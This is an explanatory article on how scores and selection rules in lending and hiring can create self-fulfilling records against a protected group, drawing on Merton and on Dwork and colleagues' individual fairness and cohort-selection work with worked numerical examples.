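# Self-fulfilling prophecy in automated decisions: how early unfavourable scores for a group can justify later discrimination

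## How a prediction about a group can produce its own evidence

A self-fulfilling prophecy is an initially false belief that leads to actions which make it true or make it look true. When banks, employers and courts use computer systems to rate people, the belief can be a score. If the scores for members of some group are too low, the resulting decisions may leave the group with a poor record, which then becomes a reason to turn away more of its members.

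A hypothetical lender has applicants from two groups, S and T. S is a protected group, meaning one that anti-discrimination rules exist to protect, such as a group defined by race or sex. T is everyone else. A thousand people from each group apply, and the lender approves 200 from each. Two years later, 12 of the borrowers from T and 30 of those from S have defaulted. The lender's managers point out that they gave both groups the same chance and that S did worse, so next year they intend to approve 200 people from T and 100 from S. Their reasoning is natural enough and requires no ill will, but whether it is sound depends on several things that can't be learned from the two default rates.

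Suppose the lender uses a system that gives each applicant a score, a number that predicts an outcome, in this case repayment. The lender picks a cut-off and approves whoever scores above it. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, writes this rule as D = 1 if ŷ > τ, and D = 0 otherwise, where ŷ is the prediction, τ the cut-off and D the decision. Nobody knows the true outcome, Y, on the day of the decision. When a loan ends, the lender records it as "repaid" or "defaulted", and this record is the outcome label. Retraining means fitting the system again on newer labels, so past borrowers' outcomes change the scores of future applicants.

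Applicants the lender rejected never get a label, because they had no loan to repay. Data with this gap are said to have selective labels. A group's track record consists of the labels of the applicants the lender selected, which for S means 200 people out of 1,000.

The lender's equal shares satisfy statistical parity, the condition that each group receives each decision at the same rate. A single cut-off will usually approve different shares of S and T, so a lender that wants equal shares may need a different cut-off for each group. Statistical parity doesn't determine which people within each group get loans.

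A group's record can affect the scores of its individual members. In its *Assurance of Discontinuance* with the student lender Earnest, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office described a model that Earnest used for refinancing student loans. Until September 2017, one of the model's inputs was the Cohort Default Rate, a government figure for the average rate of default among borrowers from a given college. An applicant's college therefore affected their score, and a higher score brought better loan terms. The office alleged that this input penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Earnest denied the allegations but agreed to pay $2.5 million and stop using the variable, according to the office's press release, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). The case documents at most half of a feedback loop, because other people's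 defaults counted against applicants but nobody alleged that Earnest's own decisions had caused those defaults.

### Merton's bank and Merton's strikebreakers

The term "self-fulfilling prophecy" comes from the American sociologist Robert K. Merton, who defined it in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) as "a false definition of the situation" that prompts new behaviour, which "makes the originally false conception come true".

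Merton's first illustration is an imaginary bank in 1932. The Last National Bank is sound, with much of its money in assets that it can sell quickly. When a rumour spreads that it is insolvent, depositors who believe it hurry to withdraw their savings, the queue alarms others, and within two days the bank has failed. Merton writes that "the prophet will cite the actual course of events as proof" of having been right all along. Readers know that the rumour was false at first only because Merton tells them the bank was solvent. The lender with its two default rates has no such information about what S's borrowers were like beforehand.

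Merton was mainly concerned with race in the United States. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions and justified this with what they took to be facts: these workers came from the non-industrial South, knew nothing of collective bargaining, accepted low wages and broke strikes. Merton accepted that Black workers had broken strikes, but argued that their exclusion from unions had caused this. After the First World War, thousands of Black workers were unemployed and shut out of unions, and employers facing strikes offered them jobs.

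As evidence, Merton pointed out that Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared from industries whose unions had since admitted Black workers. This is the right kind of test because it looks at whether behaviour changes when treatment does. But the evidence is weak, since Merton gave no figures and the unions that admitted Black workers may have differed from the rest in other ways. He did give figures for bank suspensions, which averaged 2,276 a year around the crash of 1929 and 28 a year in the twelve years after the federal government began to insure deposits. Other banking laws came in at the same time and the economy recovered, so insurance cannot explain the whole decline, but it did remove depositors' reason to join a bank run.

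Another of his examples is more doubtful. Mississippi spent five times as much on the average white pupil as on the average Black pupil, and one of its politicians then cited the scarcity of Black physicians as proof that Black people were inferior. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, the sociologist Michael Biggs (2011) suspects that this belief was largely a rationalisation of hatred and fear. If so, white officials would have underfunded Black children's schools even if they had thought more highly of the children's intelligence. Biggs proposes a counterfactual test, which is to ask whether the outcome would have been different if only the belief had changed. The answer matters in practice because a lender that sincerely misjudges S may change course when someone shows it the mistake, whereas a lender that uses the figures as a pretext will find other figures.

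Biggs also adjusts Merton's requirement that the belief be false at the start, because sometimes there is no prior fact that could make it true or false. If police attack an unruly crowd and the crowd fights back, it may make little sense to ask whether the crowd was "really" peaceable before the police arrived. Biggs requires only that restraint would have led to a different result, and therefore speaks of beliefs that are "false or arbitrary". There may often be no prior fact about creditworthiness either, since whether people repay depends partly on how much they have to pay.

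### Copied prejudice, real effects and misleading records

A scoring system can treat a group badly without a self-fulfilling prophecy. Suppose that loan officers used to mark down applicants from S out of prejudice, and that engineers train a system to reproduce the officers' decisions. The system will also mark down applicants from S, but no prediction has come true or appeared to, because the training labels were the officers' opinions. In the Earnest case, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged something similar, that the company had designed one model at least partly to replicate earlier lending decisions that the office considered arbitrary, though it did not say that they were due to prejudice. Training on repayment data instead of the officers' opinions would stop a system from copying their prejudice, but it would not help when the prediction itself affects repayment.

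A prediction can help cause the outcome it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a bank whose system rates an applicant as high risk. The bank charges a higher interest rate to cover the risk, the payments strain the borrower's budget, and the borrower really does default because of them. Machine learning researchers use the term "performative prediction" for any prediction that changes the outcome it predicts, whether it makes that outcome more or less likely. A hospital's forecast that a patient will soon be readmitted, for example, may prompt follow-up care that keeps the patient at home, which makes the forecast wrong. In criminal justice, *Making a Murderer* (Khosrowi and van Basshuysen) discusses a defendant who is jailed because a risk tool rates them as likely to reoffend, and who then reoffends mainly because of the effects of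 jail.

In other cases, the prediction changes the record without changing the conduct being recorded. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, a philosophical analysis, gives the hypothetical example of a teacher who expects a certain pupil to succeed and so marks that pupil's work more generously. Similarly, police who patrol one district more heavily record more of the crime that happens there. A record can also mislead because of who is included in it. If the lender happened to approve the weaker applicants from S, the average in its files would misrepresent the group even though every default was genuine and correctly recorded.

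Scholars disagree about whether a prediction that only appears to come true is a self-fulfilling prophecy in Merton's sense. For Biggs, a teacher's prediction that a pupil will be a high achiever qualifies only if the pupil becomes one. A teacher who merely perceives high achievement is showing confirmation bias, the habit of seeing what one expects. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* counts both cases, and distinguishes "substantive" sensitivity, where the prediction affects the person, from "interpretive" sensitivity, where it affects the measurement. The broader usage is more helpful for the lender's purposes, because a default caused by high interest looks the same in its files as one that would have happened on any terms. The distinction matters again for anyone repairing the system, because better record-keeping will not help a borrower whose interest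 rate is too high.

This problem is hard to notice because people usually check a prediction by comparing it with the outcome, and a forecast that brings about its own outcome passes that check. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* refers to "errors without error signals" and describes two ways in which they build up. The lender may leave its system unchanged and trust it more after each apparent success, or it may retrain the system on the defaults, which lowers the scores. The second is a feedback loop in the strict sense, a process in which a system's decisions shape the data used for its later decisions. Either way, the lender treats outcomes it helped produce as independent evidence. The more opaque the system, the more its users depend on comparing forecasts with outcomes, even though that comparison can no longer reveal the error.

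### The track-record argument

The inference from "they did worse" to "approve fewer of them" can be called the track-record argument. In the lender's case it needs these premises:

1. The lender chose the members of both groups by the same standard.
2. It observed enough members of each group, and still observes enough, to correct its errors.
3. It recorded outcomes in the same way for both.
4. Its own decision did not cause the outcome.
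5. The group's qualifications do not depend on how others have treated it or on the treatment it expects.
6. A real difference in outcomes justifies unequal treatment.

If any of them fails, the default figures do not support the conclusion. Applicants from S might still be worse risks on average, but the lender would not have shown it.

Equal approval rates do not show that the lender held both groups to the same standard. It might have chosen carefully among applicants from T and carelessly among those from S. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) lists choosing the "wrong" members of a group, whether from malice or by picking at random, as a discriminatory practice. Unequal standards can also make a group's record misleadingly good. Merton noticed that a larger share of Black high-school graduates than of white ones went on to college, and explained that the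 Black graduates were more highly selected because they had already got past so many barriers.

The lender has enough observations to rule out chance, which is the easiest thing to check. If both groups had the same underlying default rate, a gap as large as 30 defaults against 12 in samples of 200 would occur by chance less than once in a hundred times. With 20 borrowers from each group, 3 defaults against 1 would be almost no evidence of a difference. But a large sample doesn't correct for choosing the wrong borrowers. If the lender picked 20,000 people in the same way, the result would be just as misleading, and the lender would be more confident in it. The lender also has to keep lending to some borrowers from S, because otherwise it will have no new repayments that could show its prediction was wrong.

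Baumann raises the problem of records by asking what happens if the police are less likely to catch reoffenders from some groups than from others. A lender's records can have a similar problem. Its staff may phone late payers from T and allow them another month, but record late payers from S as defaults straight away, so that the same conduct is labelled differently.

Even if the records are accurate, the borrowers from S may have paid more interest. If they did, the files don't directly show how many of the 30 would have defaulted on T's terms, because no borrower had both loans.

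The premise about qualifications concerns an earlier stage, people's circumstances when they apply. Years of refusals may have left members of S with less savings, or the expectation of refusal may have discouraged them from building the kind of history that lenders reward. Unlike the premises about selection and recording, this one can be false while the forecast remains accurate, just as a unionist in 1920 might have predicted correctly that Black workers would break a strike. If it is false, the lender cannot justifiably present the gap as a fact about S in which it and other lenders had no part, or assume that the gap would persist if lenders treated S differently.

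Whether a real difference between groups justifies unequal treatment is a moral question that no amount of repayment data can settle. Baumann, again discussing reoffending, asks what follows if the predicted outcome is not a morally justifiable ground for treating people differently. Economists call it statistical discrimination when someone treats people differently because of beliefs about their group's average, without hostility to the group. The lender's plan fits that description even if all its figures are correct. Of the 200 borrowers from S, 170 did not default, and next year's applicants who resemble them would lose their chance of a loan because the other 30 did.

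## Choosing the wrong members of a group

The track-record argument holds only if the lender chose its borrowers from S and T by the same standard. In 2011 Dwork and colleagues described how a "vendor", such as a bank, employer or advertiser, could violate this condition while approving equal shares of both groups. The "Self-fulfilling prophecy" entry in their paper's closing "Catalog of Evils" describes a vendor who deliberately picks the "wrong" members of S to build a bad track record for the group, and is willing to harm itself to do so. The entry also covers a less malicious vendor, who picks members of S at random instead of looking for qualified ones and so gives S a bad record by accident.

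The malicious vendor doesn't need to hold a false belief about S. It may know that S has many qualified members and avoid choosing them because they are qualified. The false belief arises later, when a new manager or a regulator reads the record and takes it as evidence about the group.

In the main text, Dwork and colleagues give the deliberate version as an example of what statistical parity does not rule out. They add a variant that they say "apparently occurs" when firms choose people to interview. Auditors check that a firm interviews enough minority candidates, but the firm takes less care to invite the strongest ones, who might compete well with the better non-minority candidates. Their source is a private communication from the legal scholar Tal Zarsky. They name no firm and give no figures, so the example does not show how common the practice is.

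### Twenty places for each group

Suppose an employer has 100 applicants from S and 100 from T. In each group, 30 people are qualified and have a 90% chance of succeeding in the job, while 70 are unqualified and have a 30% chance. The employer hires 20 people from each group. It hires only qualified people from T, but how many of the S hires are likely to succeed depends on how the employer chooses them.

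| Whom the employer takes | Qualified people among the 20 | Expected successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, qualified only | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| S, qualified only | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| S, at random | 6 | 9.6 | 48% |
| S, unqualified only | 0 | 6 | 30% |

A random 20 from S will include about 6 qualified people, who produce 5.4 successes, and 14 unqualified people, who produce 4.2.

Statistical parity holds no matter how the employer treats S. Dwork and colleagues describe a decision procedure as a mapping M that gives each person a probability of each outcome. M(S) is the average of these probabilities over S, and M(T) is the average over T. The procedure satisfies statistical parity up to a bias ε if D(M(S), M(T)) ≤ ε, where D is the statistical distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. When the only outcomes are acceptance and rejection,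 D is the difference between the groups' acceptance rates. Both rates here are 0.2, so D is 0. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) notes that the condition is still a standard measure and has several other names, including demographic parity and equal acceptance rate.

If the employer picks at random from S, the record is a good estimate of the success rate among all S's applicants, which is 48%, the same as in T. The employer's mistake is comparing it with T's 90%, which describes only T's best applicants. A significance test wouldn't reveal this mistake, because 20 random applicants from S would do as well as the 20 from T fewer than two times in a thousand.

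### Carelessness without ill will

An employer can choose badly from one group without being lazy or hostile. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) point out in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that a system may accept qualified people from one group and unqualified people from another because it has little or no training data on the second. Tolan (2018) gives a hypothetical example from criminal justice in *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making*. If courts release women more often than men, they observe more outcomes for women, and a system trained on these data will predict women's behaviour more accurately than men's. The courts can then release the same share of each sex and still choose less accurately among the men, so the released men have worse outcomes.

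Applying one rule to everybody can also select the wrong members of a group. Dwork and colleagues imagine that the most talented students in S go into science and engineering and the less talented into finance, while in T it is the other way round. An organisation that doesn't know this and looks for people in economics will get some of the strongest members of T and some of the weakest members of S. For the track-record argument, "the same standard" therefore has to mean a rule that is equally good at finding qualified people in both groups, and such a rule may have to take group membership into account.

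Software meant to make decisions fairer can make the choice within a group more random. Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024), in *Reranking individuals*, ran seven such methods on five datasets and examined how each affected people within the same group. One method, equalized odds postprocessing, calculates how many decisions to change and then picks which ones at random. The extra people it accepts from the protected group are therefore chosen at random from those the original model rejected, regardless of their scores.

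Another method, Learning Fair Representations, transforms the data to remove information correlated with group membership. On census data about who earns more than $50,000, it brought the acceptance rates of men and women to within half a percentage point of each other, partly because it accepted almost nobody. Its rankings within each sex were hardly better than chance, scoring 0.50 for women and 0.51 for men on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The original model scored 0.81 and 0.83. Rankings this poor would damage both groups' records about equally. On data about criminal defendants, however, the method scored 0.59 for Black defendants and 0.70 for the others, down from 0.81 and 0.82, and the acceptance rates were far from equal. Goethals and colleagues used the methods' default settings and measured rankings, not the records that would follow from them, so their results show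 how the problem could arise in practice but not that it has.

Setting a separate cut-off for each group can also produce parity, and it preserves the order within each group. Goethals and colleagues use a theorem to argue that reordering people within a group makes sense only if the scores are biased within that group as well as between groups. The employer could take the 20 highest scorers from each group and get 18 successes from each, provided the scores separate qualified from unqualified people equally well in S and T.

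### Checking outcomes

Hardt and colleagues propose replacing parity with "equal opportunity", which requires that people who would succeed have the same chance of acceptance in every group. In the example, 48 people in each group would succeed, 27 of them qualified and 21 unqualified. The employer accepts 18 of T's 48 (37.5%). From S, it accepts 9.6 of the 48 (20%) if it picks at random and 6 (12.5%) if it picks unqualified people, so both ways of choosing violate equal opportunity.

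But Hardt and colleagues assume that the outcomes are available, and the employer never learns how the people it rejected would have done. An auditor might fill the gap by assuming that rejected members of each group would have succeeded as often as accepted ones. After the deliberate scheme, S would seem to contain 30 potential successes and T 90. The employer would seem to have accepted 20% of them in each group (6 of 30 and 18 of 90), so it would pass. This assumption makes any selection that satisfies parity appear to satisfy equal opportunity too.

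### Comparing people in pairs

Dwork and colleagues avoid the need for outcomes by comparing applicants with one another before the decision. Their condition, now known as individual fairness, is that people who are similar for the task should have similar chances of each decision. It relies on a similarity metric, d, a function that states how alike any two people are for that task, with 0 meaning that there is no relevant difference. For every pair of people x and y, the condition is

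D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y),

where Mx and My are the probabilities that the procedure gives to x and y. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. With only acceptance and rejection, it means that two people's chances of acceptance may differ by no more than the distance between them.

To apply it to the employer, let d be 0 between equally qualified people, whatever their group, and 1 between a qualified and an unqualified person. Suppose the employer picks at random from the people it is willing to take. Each qualified member of T has a 20 in 30 chance (0.67) of being picked, and unqualified members have no chance. The malicious employer gives each unqualified member of S a 20 in 70 chance (0.29) and qualified members no chance. The careless employer gives everyone in S a chance of 0.20.

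| Pair | Largest gap allowed | Gap, malicious | Gap, careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified S and qualified T | 0 | **0.67** | **0.47** |
| Unqualified S and unqualified T | 0 | **0.29** | **0.20** |
| Qualified S and unqualified S | 1 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Qualified T and unqualified T | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Qualified S and unqualified T | 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Unqualified S and qualified T | 1 | 0.38 | 0.47 |

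The gaps in bold break the condition, and each is between a member of S and an equally qualified member of T. A condition that applied only within S would not stop either employer. The careless employer treats all members of S alike, which satisfies any such condition. The malicious employer would break it only if the metric put qualified and unqualified people less than 0.29 apart, but a metric equal to the difference in their chances of success would put them 0.6 apart.

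Dwork and colleagues give a slightly different explanation when they discuss an advertising network. They write that the condition will "disallow arbitrary distinctions between protected individuals" and that this prevents both the self-fulfilling prophecy and "reverse tokenism". But random selection makes no distinctions within S, and the malicious employer's distinction between qualified and unqualified people is perverse but not arbitrary.

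Their explanation works better for reverse tokenism, another entry in the catalogue. A bank that has refused a member of S expects an accusation of discrimination, so it also refuses one obviously better-qualified member of T and points to that person in its defence. One extra refusal barely changes T's acceptance rate, so a parity test doesn't detect it. The refusal does violate individual fairness, because the token applicant closely resembles other strong members of T who had a high chance of acceptance. Comparing applicants within one group is enough here, although that group is T, not the protected one.

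Individual fairness doesn't require the employer to choose well. The metric measures how similar applicants are, not which are better, and Dwork and colleagues deliberately leave the vendor (here, the employer) free to pursue its own aims. The employer could give all 200 applicants the same chance, or take only unqualified people from both groups. But if the metric treats equally qualified people as alike, the employer can't choose badly only from S, so it can't create a gap between two identical groups.

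### When S has fewer qualified applicants

When two groups are identical, individual fairness implies statistical parity. When they differ, Dwork and colleagues prove that the largest difference in acceptance rates that individual fairness allows equals the "Earthmover distance" between the groups, provided no two people are more than 1 apart. This is the smallest average distance that the members of one group would have to move for it to match the other. If S had only 10 qualified applicants and T still had 30, 20 people in every 100 would have to move a distance of 1, so the acceptance rates could differ by up to 20 percentage points.

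Suppose a regulator nevertheless insists on 20 acceptances from each group. Individual fairness requires that all qualified people have the same chance of acceptance, q, and all unqualified people the same chance, u. The employer would then accept 10q + 90u people from S and 30q + 70u from T. These numbers are equal only if q = u, so the employer would have to hold a lottery among all the applicants and ignore their qualifications.

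To avoid this, Dwork and colleagues propose "fair affirmative action", a procedure that keeps parity and individual fairness within each group, but only tries to keep violations of individual fairness between S and T small. It first matches members of S to members of T, using everyone in T equally, keeping the total distance between matched people as low as possible, and giving similar members of S similar matches. It then sets the chances for T and gives each member of S the chances of their match.

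In the example, the procedure matches the 10 qualified members of S to qualified members of T. It must also use T's other 20 qualified members, so each of the 90 unqualified members of S has a 2 in 9 chance of a qualified match. If T's qualified members have a 0.67 chance of acceptance and its unqualified members have no chance, then S's qualified members also have a 0.67 chance and its unqualified members have a chance of about 0.15. The employer accepts about 7 qualified and 13 unqualified people from S and can expect 10 successes. The expected number would be 7.2 if the employer picked 20 people at random, 6 if it picked only unqualified people, and 12 if it picked the best 20. The procedure therefore provides some of the protection of the strict comparison between S and T. Dwork and colleagues mention protection against the self-fulfilling prophecy as one of its advantages over simply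 dropping that comparison.

The vendor also has less influence over what happens to S. Its preferences about members of S affect decisions only through those members' matches in T, so it can't harm strong members of S without also harming strong members of T. Dwork and colleagues allow a version that ignores the vendor's preferences about S entirely, which might suit a vendor that knows little about S or has a history of discriminating against it.

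Even when the employer chooses honestly, S ends up with a much worse record than T, 50% against 90%. Had the employer accepted everyone, the rates would have been 36% and 48%, a gap of 12 percentage points instead of 40. Equal acceptance rates forced the employer to accept lower-ranked members of S, so anyone who assumes that both groups met the same standard will overestimate the difference between them. *A Framework for Fairer Machine Learning in Organizations* (2020) recommends parity as a long-term goal that organisations should enforce strictly only when the groups' circumstances are similar enough.

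Dwork and colleagues also consider the possibility that the metric is wrong because it doesn't reflect potential that people in S had no chance to develop. One could then adjust it so that the strongest members of S count as similar to the strongest members of T. An employer that did this would judge people by what they might have achieved with equal resources, and the immediate record might not support its judgments.

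### Why a vendor would do it

Dwork and colleagues themselves call the deliberate scheme "senseless". If the groups are identical, the employer loses 12 of the 18 successes it could have had from S and gains only an excuse to reject more good applicants. A firm that cared only about profit would have no reason to do this.

The employer could have a reason to choose unqualified members of S deliberately if parity were costing it money. Suppose S has 10 qualified applicants and T has 30. Without the parity rule, the employer would fill its 40 places with those 40 people and expect 36 successes. If it has to take 20 from each group, it can expect 30 at best. Filling S's places with unqualified people for a year would lose it 6 more, but if the regulator dropped the rule because of the resulting record, the employer would gain 6 in every later year and so recover the loss in the first. This shows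 only that the incentive can exist, and Dwork and colleagues cite no vendor that has acted on it.

Decision-makers may also lose little by choosing badly. A prejudiced manager doesn't personally bear the firm's losses, and an interview doesn't commit a firm to hiring anyone. A firm that interviews weak minority candidates wastes a few hours but passes its audit, and it can later point out how few of them deserved an offer. Careless selection also saves money at first, because assessing people takes work. The survey *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) criticizes statistical parity for its "laziness", because an employer can satisfy it by choosing men carefully and women at random.

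An outsider can rarely prove which motive a vendor had. Dwork and colleagues' framework doesn't require such proof, because it doesn't assume the vendor can be trusted. In their advertising example, a trusted "data owner" holds people's data and assigns each person to a category, while the vendor only states its preferences. The same constraints apply whether those preferences come from malice, ignorance or ordinary commercial judgement.

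### Where the metric comes from

This all depends on a similarity metric, and Dwork and colleagues admit that justifying its availability is "one of the most challenging aspects" of their approach. Their main reply is that institutions already use such metrics without calling them that. Lenders use credit scores, and some colleges combine grades with test results. Dwork and colleagues want the metrics to be public and open to challenge, and expect that typically a regulator would impose them or a civil rights organisation would propose them. Where the truth is unavailable, they would accept society's best approximation. *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning* (2018) defends the approach similarly, citing credit scores and insurance risk scores.

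*Measurement and Fairness* (2019) objects that similarity between people is an "essentially contested" idea, meaning that people disagree about what it is and not just about how to measure it, so society may have no agreed approximation. Credit scores are also an awkward example here because they depend partly on past lending, and a loan that someone couldn't afford may have lowered their score.

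Progress in practice has been slow. *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (2020) called the lack of a widely accepted metric the main barrier to using individual fairness. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) acknowledges that choosing a metric takes deep knowledge of the case, but uses Euclidean distance to compare people "for simplicity". Euclidean distance reflects which differences matter for a job or a loan only to the extent that the choice and scaling of the variables happen to do so.

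A more promising approach is to ask people about particular cases. Dwork and colleagues suggest consulting an expert panel and ask how few questions could approximate the whole metric. Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, develops a method that uses a limited number of queries to a human "fairness arbiter". The thesis *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) describes work by Gillen and colleagues in which a regulator can recognise unfairness when they see it but never has to define similarity.

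This suits the employer's case, because all the violations are in comparisons between similar people from different groups. A panel could compare the files of a rejected member of S and an accepted member of T and judge whether they were equally qualified, without a general theory of similarity. *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* (Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues) argues that any failure of individual fairness ought to produce finite evidence of this kind. Here the panel would need either many pairs of decisions or access to the probabilities themselves, since equal applicants can have different luck in a fair lottery.

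### A metric learned from a spoiled record

Learning the metric from past outcomes can reintroduce the fault. Suppose the employer has records of all kinds of people from T, but its only records for S come from a year in which it deliberately chose unqualified people. If its system learns a separate pattern for each group, it has no example of a qualified person from S and may predict a 30% chance of success for everyone in the group. If the metric is the difference between two people's predicted chances, qualified members of S are then at distance 0 from unqualified ones. Individual fairness would have blocked the original scheme, but with this metric it forbids the employer from preferring the qualified members of S, which helps to preserve the scheme's results.

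Fair affirmative action wouldn't fix this. The distorted metric doesn't distinguish between members of S, so they must all get the same matches in T. Each therefore has T's average chance of acceptance, which is 20%. The result is the same as the careless employer's lottery, with 9.6 expected successes.

*On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) notes that individual fairness shifts responsibility from the predictor to the metric. If the metric uses group membership, directly or indirectly, decisions that satisfy individual fairness may still discriminate. Leaving group membership out doesn't fully solve the problem, because the same fact can mean different things in different groups, as the example of students in economics and engineering shows.

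A record from random selection is easier to correct because it will include about 6 qualified people from S. Comparing them with qualified people from T should show similar success rates, although 6 people is a very small sample. The deliberate scheme selects no qualified people from S, so its record doesn't allow this comparison.

Dwork and colleagues partly anticipate the difficulty. They expect machine learning to be most useful for setting distances between people in the same group, and say that comparisons across groups may need human insight and knowledge of the field. Human input would protect the comparison between S and T, which the defence against the scheme depends on. But in the employer's case the distances within S are also wrong, so human judges would have to examine those too.

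Human judgement can also be biased. Ilvento assumes an arbiter who is free of explicit biases and knows the field well, but Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, warns that metrics learned from people may encode their implicit biases. Fleisher also argues that individual fairness needs prior moral judgements and so can't serve as the definition of fairness. The risk of bias is greater when the metric is learned from past judgements. *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019) notes that it may be easier to use people's past judgements of individuals than to collect new comparisons between them. If those past judgements came from managers who had already read S's record, the metric would reproduce the record's fault.

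Any choice of metric rests on an assumption about how far to trust the data. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) describes two such assumptions, which Friedler and colleagues had named. Under "what you see is what you get", measured differences between people approximate the real ones. Under "we're all equal", the groups are on average similar in the qualities that matter, and one may adjust the metric to reflect this. The second assumption is true of the employer's original 200 applicants, but the employer couldn't discover that from its records, in which every recruit from S was unqualified.

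## How the order of candidates decides who is chosen

An employer can give one group a bad record without judging any of its members. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) examines what happens when a fair procedure becomes part of a larger system, such as one that must fill a fixed number of places. Dwork and Ilvento call the task of filling those places cohort selection, and its result can depend heavily on the order in which the system considers the candidates.

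Suppose an employer has ten jobs, five for men and five for women, and 50 applicants of each sex. Each group has one applicant with each score from 1 to 50, and the scores are accurate. The employer takes the first five men and the first five women to arrive. Both groups have an acceptance rate of 10%, which satisfies statistical parity. Dwork and Ilvento prove that a rule of this kind achieves parity whatever order the applicants arrive in, even if the employer doesn't know how many people will apply, as long as the employer knows what share of the places each group should get.

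Suppose someone who controls the queue sends in the men from best to worst and the women from worst to best. The men hired score 46 to 50, an average of 48, and the women hired score 1 to 5, an average of 3. In a random order, the hires from both groups would average about 25.5, so the whole 45-point gap comes from the order of the queue.

Dwork and Ilvento warn that hiring under-qualified women while qualified ones wait further back in the queue can "poison future decisions" and help to justify hiring fewer women. A year later, the firm's files show five men who did well and five women who did badly, but may omit the order of arrival and the 45 women whom the employer never considered. A manager who knows that both sexes faced the same rule and acceptance rate seems to have good evidence about women. If the manager then gives eight places to men and two to women, and the queue keeps its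 order, the men hired will average 46.5 and the women 1.5. The gap is still 45 points, so the decision appears justified.

The track-record argument requires the employer to hold everybody to the same standard. The employer applied one rule to everybody, but it did not meet that requirement, because a man who scores 50 is certain of a job and a woman who scores 50 has no chance. Individual fairness would have ruled out this difference in treatment.

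Dwork and Ilvento admit that the example is contrived, but a much less tidy order can also cause harm. They point out that people with friends or relatives at a company are likely to hear about its jobs first. If a mostly male staff tells its most capable male friends, and women apply in no particular order, the first five men might average 48 and the first five women 25.5. The employer would get the same result by choosing carefully among the men and picking the women at random.

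A harmful order can also be hard to spot. Someone could arrange a queue that looks random with respect to talent and sex but puts parents near the end. An employer that doesn't record who has children couldn't notice this.

### Choosing before everyone has applied

An employer can't always replace parity with individual fairness. Dwork and Ilvento prove that no individually fair rule can fill a fixed number of places if the employer must answer each applicant before seeing the next, doesn't know how many will come, and can't control their order.

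If exactly ten people apply for the ten jobs, the employer has to hire them all. As they arrive, it can't tell whether an eleventh will follow, so it has to hire the first ten every time. The first ten are therefore certain to be hired, and an eleventh has no chance. Individual fairness allows a difference that large only between people the metric rates as different as possible, but the eleventh applicant may be just as good as the others. Dwork and Ilvento considered letting the employer occasionally miss its hiring target when few people apply, but concluded that this doesn't work when the number of applicants can vary widely.

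The employer is in a better position if it can collect all the applications first. Dwork and Ilvento propose a procedure called PermuteThenClassify:

1. Put all the applications in random order.
2. Go through them one at a time, using an individually fair classifier that accepts each person with some probability.
3. Stop when the places are full.
4. If the applications left ever number no more than the places left, accept everyone who remains.

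In any single run, people near the front are still more likely to get a decision before the places run out. But every order that puts one person early and another late is as likely as the same order with the two swapped. Dwork and Ilvento compare the two people across each such pair of orders and show that the difference in their chances of selection is never larger than the difference in their chances of being accepted by the classifier, and can be smaller.

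In the example, suppose the classifier accepts each person with a probability equal to their score divided by 50, so that someone who scores 50 is certain to pass and someone who scores 25 has an even chance. The men and women hired will then both average about 34. This is better than the 25.5 that a lottery would give, but well short of the 48 from taking the top five in each group. The procedure doesn't guarantee five of each sex, but the employer can run it separately for men and women. Because the two groups are identical here, running it separately also keeps comparisons between men and women fair.

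One weakness is that the classifier may be suited to a different number of places than the employer has to fill. If it normally accepts very few people and there are many jobs, most of them will go to whoever is at the end of the list. Dwork and Ilvento also propose drawing a whole group at once, where each possible group's chance of being drawn is proportional to the sum of its members' acceptance probabilities. This uses the classifier's information better, but the number of possible groups can be very large. For example, there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 people from 100.

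Neither procedure is much help to an employer that must decide on each candidate as they arrive. If candidates already arrive in random order and the employer knows how many are coming, it can run PermuteThenClassify without the shuffle. If it knows the number but an adversary controls the order, Dwork and Ilvento offer only a lottery, in which the employer randomly picks ten of the hundred places in the order beforehand and hires whoever arrives in them. Everyone then has a 10% chance of being hired, regardless of qualifications.

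Employers can often avoid the problem by delaying some of their answers. *Fair and Useful Cohort Selection* (Bairaktari, Langton and colleagues, 2022) describes methods in which the employer either rejects each applicant or keeps them on hold until the end. One method keeps at most 2k + 1/ε people on hold, where k is the number of places and ε is how far the gap between two people's chances of being chosen may exceed the permitted gap. For ten places, the limit is 40 people if ε is 5 percentage points and 120 if it is 1 point. The larger number is more than the whole pool in the example, but not many for a firm with thousands of applicants.

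### People who never join the queue

Shuffling the applications can't help people who never saw the job advertised. A website may have room for only one advert, and Dwork and Ilvento show that two advertisers who each choose their audience fairly can produce an unfair result when they compete for that space. Suppose a man and a woman with the same technical skills would each have a 50% chance of seeing an advert for a technical job. If a second advertiser has priority and takes the space 20% of the time for the man and 80% of the time for the woman, his chance of seeing the technical job falls to 40% and hers to 10%.

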